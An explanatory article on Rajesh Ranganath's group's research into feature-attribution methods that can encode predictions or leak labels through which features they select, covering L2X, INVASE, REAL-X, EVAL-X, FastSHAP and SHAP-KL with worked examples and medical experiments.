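# Rajesh Ranganath on explanations that encode predictions

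## What it means for an explanation to encode a prediction

Rajesh Ranganath is an associate professor of computer science and data science at New York University. The NYU Center for Data Science lists probabilistic modelling, approximate inference and machine learning for healthcare among his research areas. He leads Rajesh Lab, which works partly from the university's medical centre. Between 2021 and 2024, he and his co-authors published four papers on methods for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. Three of them deal directly with one fault in these methods, which is that the choice of which facts to show can reveal the prediction even when the facts themselves are unrelated to it.

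Neil Jethani was a lead author of the first three papers. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found the fault in explainers that learn alongside a predictor. One of these explainers let its predictor classify handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2022), with Ian Covert as a third equal lead author, sped up the computation of Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit among features. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023), which Jethani and Adriel Saporta led jointly, examined label leakage, in which an explainer that has the observed label passes information about it into the explanation. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), with Aahlad Puli and Nhi Nguyen as equal lead authors, was the first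 of the four to give the fault a general definition. Outside the group, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) calls the problem information leakage, credits the 2021 paper with identifying some cases of it first, and proposes an explainer that avoids it.

### Features, masks and scores

A predictive model takes in features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or a patient's measurements, and returns a probability for each possible label. Feature attribution methods mark or score the features that matter for one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" As examples of the methods' practical use, Puli and colleagues mention one study that found a COVID-19 detector relied on non-physiological signals in chest X-rays, and another that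 led to a new class of antibiotics.

A list of scores becomes an explanation once someone decides how many features to keep, such as the top five per cent. Puli and colleagues define an explanation as a subset of the features together with their values. If an input has three features, [a, b, c], and the explainer (the method that selects features) picks the last two, the explanation consists of the mask [0, 1, 1] and the values of b and c. The mask is needed because a value means little unless the reader knows which feature it belongs to. For example, a heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

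Most models cannot make a prediction from part of an input, so the unselected values have to be replaced with something. A common solution is masking, which replaces each of them with a mask token, a placeholder that no real feature could equal. But the original model was not trained on masked inputs, so a bad prediction may come from the unfamiliar input as much as from the loss of useful features. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a surrogate model on randomly masked inputs until it can predict the label from any subset of features. Others replace the unselected values with averages or with values drawn from the data. Each option relies on a different assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

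The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To choose between methods, users could ask experts which features ought to matter, but this is expensive, and sometimes there are no experts to ask. For instance, neural networks can predict diabetes from an electrocardiogram, but Jethani and colleagues point out that practitioners do not yet know what in the signal indicates the disease.

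That leaves prediction as the test. The 2021 paper states the goal as finding the smallest subset of features that predicts the label as well as the whole input does. A masked input contains both the selected values and a pattern of gaps, and a score based on prediction can reward information from either. If ten words of a long discharge note predict a patient's readmission as well as the full note does, those words seem to be the ones that matter, but the prediction could also depend on which words were masked.

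### Height, hair colour and pneumonia

Puli and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which each patient has either bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. An explainer receives the patient's full record, including laboratory results, symptoms and vital signs. If the probability of pneumonia given this record is high, the explainer selects the patient's height, and otherwise it selects hair colour.

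Neither fact is relevant to the diagnosis. Yet anyone who knows the rule can diagnose from these explanations as accurately as from the full record, because an explanation that shows height, whatever its value, means that pneumonia is likely. A scoring procedure that has learned the rule will rate this explainer as highly as one that picks out the fever and the cough, and a doctor who trusted the score would conclude that height is a sign of pneumonia.

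The example is deliberately contrived, but the one-pixel digit explainer learned to behave in much the same way through training, without anyone designing it to.

### The definition

The 2024 definition separates the contribution of the feature values from that of the selection. Let x be the full input, y the label, and q their joint probability distribution. Let v be a subset of the features and xᵥ their values. Let Eᵥ equal 1 when the explainer selects exactly v, and 0 otherwise.

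A person who receives an explanation showing the values r for the subset v learns two things: that xᵥ = r, and that the explainer chose v. In symbols,

q(y | explanation) = q(y | xᵥ = r, Eᵥ = 1).

Encoding occurs when the second piece of knowledge changes the prediction. Under the paper's definition, an explanation method encodes if, with positive probability, it produces explanations for which y still depends on Eᵥ once xᵥ is known. Requiring positive probability excludes cases that never occur in practice.

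Puli and colleagues prove that this is the same as two conditions holding together, again with positive probability:

- The selected values do not settle the selection: q(Eᵥ = 1 | xᵥ = r) is less than 1.
- The selection adds information about the label: q(y | xᵥ = r, Eᵥ = 1) differs from q(y | xᵥ = r, Eᵥ = 0).

The pneumonia explainer meets both conditions. Knowing that a patient is 180 cm tall is not enough to tell whether the explainer will select height. Among patients of that height, pneumonia is far more common in those for whom it selects height than in the others.

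For a method that does not encode, the selection drops out of the formula:

q(y | explanation) = q(y | xᵥ = r).

A non-encoding explanation gives information about the label only through the values it displays, which the authors call "what you see is what you get". They also claim that such an explanation contains every predictive input used to make it. This follows from the two conditions for encoding. If a feature that isn't displayed influenced which features were selected, the displayed values don't determine the selection, so the first condition holds. The explanation can then be non-encoding only if the second condition fails, meaning that the selection adds no information about the label beyond the displayed values. A hidden feature that influenced the selection and thereby added such information would make the explanation encoding, so a non-encoding explanation must display any such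 feature.

An explanation can depend on pure noise that it doesn't show and still not encode a prediction. In one of the paper's examples, the explainer picks between two features according to the sign of a random number unrelated to everything else. The number never appears in the explanation, but the explanation does not encode, because the number could not have helped anyone predict the label.

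Strictly, the guarantee is a little narrower than the slogan. The definition excludes only label information carried by the choice of features. An explainer could compare a predictive feature with a random coin flip and select features according to whether the two match. The predictive feature would influence the choice and stay hidden, but the coin flip would remove any information about the label from the choice, so the definition would count the method as non-encoding. The definition also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, since a method that always selects the same feature, however irrelevant, can never encode.

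### Three coins

The paper's smallest worked example uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each landing 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9 and the opposite of a otherwise. If c = 0, the label follows b in the same way. The explainer shows whichever coin the label follows, which is a when c = 1 and b when c = 0.

Suppose that a = 1. Four equally likely cases remain.

| b | c | Coin the explainer shows | Probability that y = 1 |
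|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | b | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | b | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | a | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | a | 0.9 |

Someone who knows only that a = 1 has to average over all four rows, which gives (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.7. Someone who also knows that the explainer selected a can discard the first two rows, and the probability rises to 0.9. If the explainer had selected b, only the first two rows would remain and the probability would be 0.5. The 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5 because the explainer selects a and b equally often.

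The gap between 0.7 and 0.9 is the encoding. Both conditions hold because the value a = 1 does not determine the selection, and the selection changes the probability that y = 1. The same happens when a = 0, where that probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and likewise for b.

This explainer is much less perverse than the one with the heights and hair colours, since it always shows the more relevant of the two coins. It hides c, which the group calls a control flow feature, meaning one that decides which other features determine the label. By itself c is useless for prediction, because y is 1 half the time whichever way c lands. It only determines which coin to look at, and the explainer has already used it to choose the coin it shows.

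The concealment is still harmful, which is easier to see in a version without noise, also in the paper. Suppose y equals a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, with a fixed at 0 and b at 1. When c = 0, the explanation is "b = 1" and the label is 1. When c = 1, the explanation is "a = 0" and the label is 0. Someone studying these explanations would see that the displayed value matches the label every time, although neither a nor b has changed, and could not find out why. They might well conclude that c is irrelevant.

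The explainer can avoid encoding by also showing c, so that it shows a and c when c = 1, and b and c when c = 0. In the noisy version, a viewer who sees a = 1 and c = 1 arrives at 0.9 from those values alone. The selection adds no information, because c = 1 already determines which pair the explainer will pick. Always showing only a would also avoid encoding, but predictions would stay at 0.7.

Showing c adds another feature to the explanation, and people generally want explanations to be short. If the explanation can include only one coin, the encoding explainer becomes hard to beat, even on the score that the group introduced in 2021 to catch such cases.

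### Explaining the data or explaining a model

Everything so far depends on the distribution q, which has two natural candidates. A medical researcher may want to know which measurements predict a disease in actual patients, while an auditor may want to know which ones predict a particular program's output, whether or not that output is correct. Puli and colleagues observe that the literature often blends these two aims, and they cite their own group's 2021 paper as an example. That paper says its target distribution can be either the population or a trained model.

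The 2024 paper distinguishes explaining the data from explaining a model by the choice of q. For the data, q is the population distribution of inputs and labels. For a model, q is F(x)p_θ(y | x), where the inputs still come from the population distribution F(x) but the labels come from the model p_θ with trained parameters θ. The definition of encoding is the same in both cases.

Whether an explainer encodes can depend on whether it is explaining the data or a model of the data. A model of the three coins might fail to learn the role of c and predict from a alone, giving y = 1 a probability of 0.9 when a = 1 and 0.1 when a = 0. The same explainer as before, which shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, encodes as an explanation of the data but not as an explanation of this model. Given a = 1, the model's probability is 0.9 whether or not the explainer selected a, and given b, it is 0.5 whether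 or not the explainer selected b. The explainer is still a poor explanation of the model, since half the time it shows a coin that the model ignores.

Using the model's labels does not fully separate the model from the data, because the inputs keep their real-world correlations. If a and b always had the same value, b would predict the output of a model that reads only a, and an explainer could show b every time without encoding anything. Researchers working on Shapley values had already disputed whether that counts as a mistake. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared attributions that respect such correlations with attributions that deliberately break them, and argued that neither is right in general. A different choice worked better in each of their two applications, credit risk modelling and biological discovery.

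## Explainers that classify a digit from one pixel

The one-pixel explainer came out of an attempt to make explanations faster. Older methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the input and recording how the output changes, which can take thousands of runs for a single input. An amortized explainer is a neural network that trains once on many inputs and can then explain a new one in a single pass.

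*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, an amortized explainer that selects a fixed number of features, set by the user. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) followed with a method that can select a different number for each input. Both methods train two networks together. The selector receives the whole input and selects which features to show, and the predictor predicts the label from the masked input.

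### One objective for two networks

Jethani and colleagues treat L2X and INVASE as versions of one joint objective. With a simple penalty on the number of features, it is

max over β and θ of E[ log q_θ(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s| ], with s drawn from q_β(s | x).

Here β and θ are the parameters of the selector and the predictor. The mask s has a 1 for each feature the selector picks, and m(x, s) is the input with the rest blanked out. The first term rewards the predictor for giving the true label a high probability, and the second penalizes each feature shown by λ. L2X has no such penalty because its number of features is fixed.

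Because m(x, s) contains the mask as well as the selected values, the predictor learns q(y | xᵥ = r, Eᵥ = 1), in the notation of the 2024 definition, instead of the intended q(y | xᵥ = r).

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The selector receives all the pixels, so it can learn to recognise the digit as well as any other classifier. Suppose that early in training it picks one pixel slightly more often for sevens than for other digits. The predictor then does better by raising its probability of a seven whenever it is given that pixel. The selector then does better by picking that pixel for more of the sevens, which makes the pixel a more reliable signal.

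If the same thing happens with the other digits, each ends up with its own pixel. The selector classifies the image and reveals the pixel for that class, and the predictor can then identify the digit from which pixel is visible, whether that pixel is black or white. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, Ranganath described the flaw as one in which "the optimal explainer makes the prediction".

Lemma 1 of the 2021 paper shows that this behavior can result from the joint objective itself, not just from bad luck in training. If the input fully determines the label, and there are no more classes than features, then an explainer that is optimal for the joint objective selects at most one feature. The proof reserves one feature for each class, which lets the predictor identify every label correctly with complete certainty. Selecting a second feature could not improve the prediction and would add λ to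 the penalty. For MNIST, there are 785 ways to show one pixel or none, and the code needs only ten of them.

Researchers working on text had already noticed that the two networks can learn a code for the class. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes an explainer that could mark a single comma in every text of one class and a single full stop in every text of the other. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) found signs of such a code in an explainer for beer reviews, which may have been using some colour words to signal good reviews and others to signal bad ones. The 2021 paper added proofs about what the joint objective favours and a way to test for such codes.

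### Leaving out troponin

A one-pixel explanation looks obviously absurd, but joint training can also produce explanations that show only relevant features and leave out an important one, as with the three coins.

Lemma 2 covers labels that follow a decision tree, where the label depends on different features at the end of different branches. The joint objective then favours leaving out the control flow features, which decide the branch. The features shown from the end of a branch already identify the branch the input took, so including a control flow feature would add λ to the penalty without giving the predictor new information.

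The paper's medical example is troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. Suppose the outlook for a patient with chest pain depends on heart imaging if troponin is high, and on other tests if it is normal. A jointly trained explainer can show the imaging for patients with high troponin and the other tests for the rest, without showing troponin itself. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which tests are visible, but a doctor reading either explanation couldn't tell that troponin mattered.

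The original tests of L2X were unlikely to reveal this. Chen and colleagues included a dataset in which a switch feature determines which other features are relevant, and L2X outperformed the competing methods on it. But they scored each method by the median rank it gave to the five relevant features among each input's ten. A perfect method ranks those five features 1 to 5, so the median is 3. A method that ranked the switch feature last and the other four first would give them ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which also have a median of 3.

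They also tested L2X on images of threes and eights, where it selected four of 49 square patches. The classifier they were explaining made the same prediction from those patches as from the full image 95.8% of the time. This test was fairer because the classifier had not trained alongside the selector, so it had no chance to learn a code with it.

### Training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues take that separation further with EVAL-X, a score for explanations from any source. It uses their surrogate model, which they call the evaluator. During the evaluator's training, a fair coin flip decides whether to mask each feature. To score an explainer, they freeze the evaluator, mask the test inputs as the explainer selects, and measure how often the evaluator gets the label right.

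The coin flips are independent of the image and its label, so the pattern of blanks carries no information about either during training. A perfectly trained evaluator would return q(y | xᵥ = r) for every subset v. If the pixel reserved for sevens is the only one visible, the evaluator can use only that pixel's value.

Training a new model on the explanations ensures that it is tested on the kind of input it was trained on, but it can also let the one-pixel explainer pass. ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a benchmark from 2019, removes features according to an explanation and retrains the model on the altered inputs. Suppose the altered images keep only the selected pixel. The new model trains on thousands of them with their labels, and the sevens all have the same pixel visible, so it learns the code just as the original predictor did.

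REAL-X builds the random masks into an explainer. It has a selector and a predictor, like L2X, but they no longer train on the same masks:

- Predictor: max over θ of E[ log q_θ(y | m(x, r)) ], where each entry of r is a fair coin flip.
- Selector: max over β of E[ log q_θ(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s| ], with s drawn from q_β(s | x).

The selector's objective is the same as before, except that θ no longer depends on s. If the selector starts choosing one particular pixel for sevens, the predictor never learns to associate that pixel with sevens, so the choice doesn't improve the selector's objective. Jethani and colleagues found that training the two networks together performed similarly to training the predictor first.

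### Digits, synthetic data and X-rays

The experiments compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and a control called BASE-X. BASE-X trains its two networks jointly but otherwise uses the same optimisation as REAL-X, so a difference between their results should come from REAL-X's random masks. For the digits and the X-rays, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting for each method that selected the fewest features while keeping its own predictor within 5% of the accuracy of a model given the whole image. The table gives the accuracy of each method's own predictor, then that of the EVAL-X evaluator on the same selections.

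| Explainer | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

On MNIST digits, L2X met the accuracy requirement with a single pixel. Its accuracy under EVAL-X was 11.4%, the same as always answering "1", the most common digit in the test images. BASE-X seemed to encode only some of the predictions, selecting very few pixels or none for ones and sevens. INVASE may have failed for a different reason. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation with so many features. REAL-X selected pixels along the strokes of the digit or in areas that distinguish one digit from another.

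REAL-X still lost seven points under EVAL-X, although its predictor and the evaluator had the same kind of training. One plausible reason is that its selector learned to exploit errors in its own predictor that a separately trained evaluator would not share.

The synthetic data tested Lemma 2 directly. Each input had eleven independent random numbers. The label depended on one of two groups of the first ten, and the sign of the eleventh determined which group. Across three such datasets, REAL-X selected the eleventh number for every input. L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, INVASE for 38% to 47%, and BASE-X for 25% to 35%.

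By the lemma, a perfectly optimised joint explainer would never select the control flow feature, so these rates partly reflect imperfect training. L2X's 62% has a simpler explanation. It came from the dataset on which L2X had to pick five features. Only four others mattered on either branch, so L2X could select the control flow feature without leaving out any of them.

The trade-off for REAL-X's advantage was that 10.7% of the features it selected on the first dataset were irrelevant, against 1.3% for INVASE. EVAL-X had clearly exposed the one-pixel code, but it was much weaker at detecting that the other methods had left out control flow features. Its accuracy was only 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher for REAL-X than for BASE-X.

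The X-ray task was to distinguish patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from those with normal images. The group used 5,600 images, about half of each kind, and kept 300 for testing. Under EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods dropped to within a few points of chance, while REAL-X scored 70.3%.

Two radiologists compared the methods on 50 of the test images. For each image, they saw the four selections in random order and ranked them by whether each showed enough to diagnose cardiomegaly, with ties allowed. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The study was small, with two raters and one disease, but people are well suited to this test because a radiologist who has never trained with the selector cannot read a prediction encoded in its choice of pixels. Doctors diagnose cardiomegaly from the width of the heart relative to the chest, and REAL-X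 tended to mark the edges of the heart.

### Hide&Seek

Ellinson and colleagues gave a more general proof in 2026. They study switch features, which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. In one of their examples, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. A jointly trained explainer can hide the temperature on every warm day if the predictor treats a missing temperature as warm.

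The proof works the same way. It starts from an ideal explainer that always shows the switch feature, and changes it to hide the feature whenever its value falls in one chosen range. The predictor then treats a hidden switch feature as having a value in that range. Its predictions are just as good, and the explanations for that range are one feature shorter, so the altered pair scores better on the joint objective. Unlike Lemma 1, this argument places no limit on the number of classes and covers numerical outputs. It also drops Lemma 2's requirement that the branches use different features.

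An explainer can therefore omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most likely range. In the synthetic datasets above, the switch is the sign of a symmetric random number, so the explainer can omit it at least half the time. Training may not find the code that makes this possible.

When Ellinson and colleagues reran those datasets 20 times each, INVASE found the switch for about 51% of inputs, L2X for about 58%, and REAL-X for 100%. Adding the switch by hand wherever INVASE had missed it raised the share of relevant features found from 83–90% to over 99%, so the switch accounted for nearly everything INVASE had missed. INVASE did worse in a test with weakly correlated features, finding the switch for only 6% of inputs on average, over one run per dataset. Rates below half are consistent with Lemma 2, because the features shown can reveal the switch's value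 on both branches.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) had obtained similar rates on one of the same datasets: about 56% for both L2X and INVASE, and 100% for REAL-X. However, they also found that REAL-X can leak information in other settings.

Ellinson and colleagues accept that REAL-X solves the switch problem, but they object that its predictor must handle any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. The predictor also trains on masks that leave about half the features visible, while a good explanation shows far fewer. On MNIST, a random mask leaves 392 pixels visible on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor will almost never have trained on an image with only a few visible pixels.

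The same objection applies to the EVAL-X evaluator, so the exact figure of 11.4% for L2X is less trustworthy. But the case against L2X doesn't depend on that figure, because the value of one pixel could not support 96% accuracy.

Their own method, Hide&Seek, returns to joint training and replaces each hidden feature with a value drawn at random from the data instead of a blank. A hidden temperature becomes some other day's temperature, which the predictor has no obvious way to distinguish from the real one. Hide&Seek also mixes real and random values in proportion to each feature's importance, whereas L2X, INVASE and REAL-X either show a feature or hide it. The mixing makes Hide&Seek easier to train. On the synthetic data it took five seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE.

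Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if features were either fully shown or fully hidden and the random values came from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. In practice they draw each value separately, which is simpler but can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

Even the ideal version is less secure than they suggest, because they treat the set of hidden features as fixed, but the selector chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose that a selector shows a coin only when it has landed heads, and that a fresh flip replaces every hidden coin. If the predictor receives tails, the coin must have been hidden, so it really landed tails. Some information gets through, but half of the hidden coins now look like heads, so the code is unreliable and training favors it less.

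In the experiments, Hide&Seek found the switch feature for a median of 100% of inputs, and for more than 99% even when the features were strongly correlated. Its developers ran these tests themselves, but they also report cases where other methods did better. After they added 89 irrelevant features to the synthetic data, INVASE identified the relevant features more accurately than Hide&Seek on one of the three datasets with a switch, and REAL-X did so by a small margin on another.

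## Fast Shapley values and explanations that leak the label

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X learn which features to select, but many widely used methods only score each feature. Shapley values are among the most popular of these scores. Ranganath and his co-authors first made them much faster to compute, and a year later found that such scores can mislead even with training on random masks.

### Dividing the credit

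Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the players are the features and the proceeds are the probability of one chosen class. Let V(S) be the probability that a model assigns to that class given only the features in the set S.

Suppose there are two features, A and B. The probability is 0.5 with neither, 0.7 with A alone, 0.6 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. A raises the probability by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. B raises it by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.2 if it is added after A, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9. This property is called efficiency.

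For d features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(d−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. Each added feature doubles the number of subsets to evaluate. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, but 96 features, as in one of the datasets below, have about 8 × 10²⁸.

KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, uses the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. The solution assigns each feature a number so that the numbers in each subset S add up as closely as possible to V(S) − V(∅), while the numbers for all features add up exactly to the value of V for the full set minus V(∅). KernelSHAP samples some of the subsets and solves the problem separately for each input.

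### How FastSHAP learns

FastSHAP trains one neural network to solve the problem for all inputs. The network takes an input x and a class y and returns a score for each feature. Jethani and colleagues train its parameters θ to minimise

E[ ( V(S) − V(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x, y; θ) )² ],

where the inner sum runs over the features in S. Each training step draws an input, a class and a subset at random. The probability of drawing a subset S is proportional to (d−1) / (C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d−|S|)), which favours very small and very large subsets.

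FastSHAP trains the network without showing it correct Shapley values, because computing them for thousands of inputs is the slow computation it is meant to avoid. Its loss needs only subset values, each of which takes one run of a model. The paper proves that, with enough data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, the scores that minimise the loss are the exact Shapley values, provided that the scores satisfy efficiency.

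To enforce efficiency, FastSHAP measures how far the scores fall short of the required total and divides the gap equally among the features. In the two-feature example, the loss uses only the subsets with one feature, so the best fit without the correction is 0.2 and 0.1. These sum to 0.3 instead of 0.4. Adding half of the missing 0.1 to each gives the correct values, 0.25 and 0.15. The correction never moves the scores further from the true values. On census data, using it throughout training cut the average distance to the true values from 0.050 to 0.023.

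By default, FastSHAP gets its subset values from a surrogate model trained on random masks before the explainer is trained. This should guard against codes, as it does in REAL-X, but this is an inference, because Jethani and colleagues give other reasons for using the surrogate. It needs only one run per subset, and it measures how informative each feature is about the prediction, even if the original model doesn't use that feature directly. A code would also help FastSHAP less than L2X, because FastSHAP's explainer never selects the masks during training.

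The safeguard doesn't cover what a user does with the scores. For the three coins described earlier, exact Shapley values for the more likely label always give the highest score to the coin that the label follows (0.3, against at most 0.2 for any other). Someone who keeps only the top feature therefore gets the encoding explainer that hides c.

### Speed and accuracy

On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues could compare FastSHAP with nearly exact values, which they obtained by running KernelSHAP until it converged. The datasets covered census records, bank marketing, company bankruptcies and news articles. Competing methods needed 200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one pass.

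On images, a harder test, FastSHAP explained 1,000 examples from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454. But FastSHAP first needed 694 minutes of training, so it saved time over KernelSHAP only when there were more than about 1,500 images to explain. Grad-CAM, which traces a class score back through an image classifier, took 0.38 minutes and needed no extra training.

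The group could not feasibly compute true Shapley values for the images, so it scored the rankings of image regions by their effect on a separately trained evaluator's accuracy. Inclusion AUC is the evaluator's average accuracy as the top-ranked regions are added, and Exclusion AUC is its average accuracy as they are removed. A good ranking has a high Inclusion AUC and a low Exclusion AUC. KernelSHAP-S (KernelSHAP with the surrogate's subset values) beat FastSHAP on Inclusion AUC, by 0.86 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.82 to 0.79 on a second image collection. FastSHAP had the best Exclusion AUC on both, with 0.42 against 0.54 for KernelSHAP-S on CIFAR-10.

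Researchers still use FastSHAP, and its drawbacks have become clearer. *GRAIL* (2026) applies the FastSHAP loss to time series and reports a speedup of about 1,000 times over its exact computation, although the explanations become less faithful when the data contain little signal. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), training FastSHAP with the language model BERT was unstable and took three days on one GPU. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) points out that few people outside industry need so many explanations of a model that doesn't change, though companies that monitor a deployed system do.

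### Evidence for one side only

Like SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, FastSHAP computes its scores for one class at a time. In 2023, Jethani and colleagues called such methods class-dependent and showed that they can make the chosen class look more likely than it is.

With only two classes, the Shapley values for one are the negatives of those for the other. If the features in the first example score 0.25 and 0.15 for one class, they score −0.25 and −0.15 for the other. When a patient's record contains evidence on both sides, the features with the top scores for "readmitted" therefore differ from those with the top scores for "not readmitted", and keeping only the top scores for one class discards the evidence against it.

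The paper gives a hypothetical discharge note that includes the words "pt denies chest pain". Given the full note, the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. An explainer for readmission gives "denies" a low score because the word makes readmission less likely. Without that word, the note seems to report chest pain, and the chance appears to be 80%.

This becomes label leakage when the explainer receives the observed label, which can happen when a researcher explains past cases with known outcomes. According to Lemma 1 of the paper, a class-dependent method can then select a subset of features that predicts the label better, on average, than all the features together.

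For example, suppose that half of the patients have a disease, and that two tests are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. An explainer that has access to the diagnosis shows a reader one test result. If the tests disagree, it shows the one that matches the diagnosis. If they agree, it picks one at random. The table gives the probability that the reader would assign to the true diagnosis.

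| Test results | Share of patients | From both tests | From the test shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both wrong | 4% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The usual score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, where values closer to zero are better. Its mean is −0.374 with both tests and −0.279 with the selected one. A reader who guesses the likelier diagnosis would be right for 96% of patients using the selected test, but for only 80% using both tests. The selected test cannot contain more evidence than the pair, so the extra accuracy comes from the diagnosis, which the explainer already had.

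The reader in this example behaves like a perfect EVAL-X evaluator and does not account for the explainer having picked the test result to favour the right answer. A surrogate trained on random masks therefore does not prevent this leak. A reader who knew the explainer's rule would be 96% sure that the result shown was correct, rather than 80%.

Puli and colleagues describe leakage as similar to encoding, since both put extra information into the explanation. But their definition of encoding covers explainers that see only the input, and they leave extending it to explainers that also see the observed label for later work. Oosterhuis and colleagues use "label leakage" for any selection that changes the probability of the label once the selected values are known, which is close to what Puli and colleagues call encoding.

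### Using the predicted class

The simplest remedy is to withhold the observed label and explain the model's predicted class instead. The prediction depends only on the input, so the explainer has no information beyond what the input contains. By Lemma 2, no method of this kind can beat the full set of features on average, whatever the data. The proof uses the standard result from information theory that processing an input cannot add information about the label.

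The guarantee holds only for the average log-likelihood. By Lemma 3, an explanation of the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for some inputs. The proof uses two binary features and three classes. The first class has probability 1 when the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and probability 0.5 otherwise, so it is always the predicted class. The first feature is 1 in 80% of cases, and the second is 1 in 50% of cases. The explainer shows the first feature when it is 1, and the second feature otherwise.

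If both features are 0, the explanation shows only that the second is 0. The first feature is usually 1 when the second is 0, so the predicted class appears to have a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5. If both features are 1, the predicted class appears to have a probability of 0.75, but the true probability is again 0.5.

Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician starting a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52% risk of death. Highlights chosen for "death" may leave out the findings that point to survival, although those findings could also affect the patient's care.

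### Scoring the whole distribution

The alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose is to value a subset by how closely it reproduces the probabilities of all the classes. They call methods that do so distribution-aware, and count REAL-X among them. Their two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, compute Shapley values with

V(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ),

where p is the surrogate and x_S stands for the values of the features in S. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[ p(y | x) / p(y | x_S) ] over labels drawn from p(y | x). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. SHAP-KL solves the least-squares problem separately for each input, while FastSHAP-KL trains a network as FastSHAP does, with one set of scores per input instead of one per class.

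Suppose the two tests in the example conflict. Together they give each diagnosis a probability of 0.5. Either test alone would give one diagnosis a probability of 0.8, a divergence of 0.22 from the prediction with both tests. Both tests therefore have a Shapley value of zero, and SHAP-KL doesn't favor the one that agrees with the diagnosis. If it must select a single test, the choice is arbitrary, and the mean log-likelihood over all patients is −0.500. This is worse than the −0.374 from both tests, as expected when half of the evidence is missing.

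### ECGs, retinal images and discharge notes

The group compared seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three medical tasks. The first was to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from a dataset of 21,430 electrocardiograms (ECGs). The second was to grade diabetic eye disease from 88,702 retinal images, and the third was to predict readmission within 30 days from 5,926 discharge summaries. The group used a surrogate to score each method on its top-ranked features, varying the number included from none to all.

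When the class-dependent methods had the observed label, many scored higher with some of the features than the surrogate did with all of them. This happened on all three datasets. Leakage would produce this result, but so could an imperfect surrogate that predicted better from a few features than from many.

SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL help separate the two explanations. By Lemma 2, they cannot truly beat the full input, so any excess must come from error. FastSHAP-KL scored slightly above the full input on the retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on the discharge notes. The class-dependent methods exceeded it by more, and Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause. That seems reasonable, although the surrogate's errors need not be equally large for every method's selections. They also checked that the surrogate matched the original model on complete inputs, but this is little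 evidence of its accuracy on small subsets.

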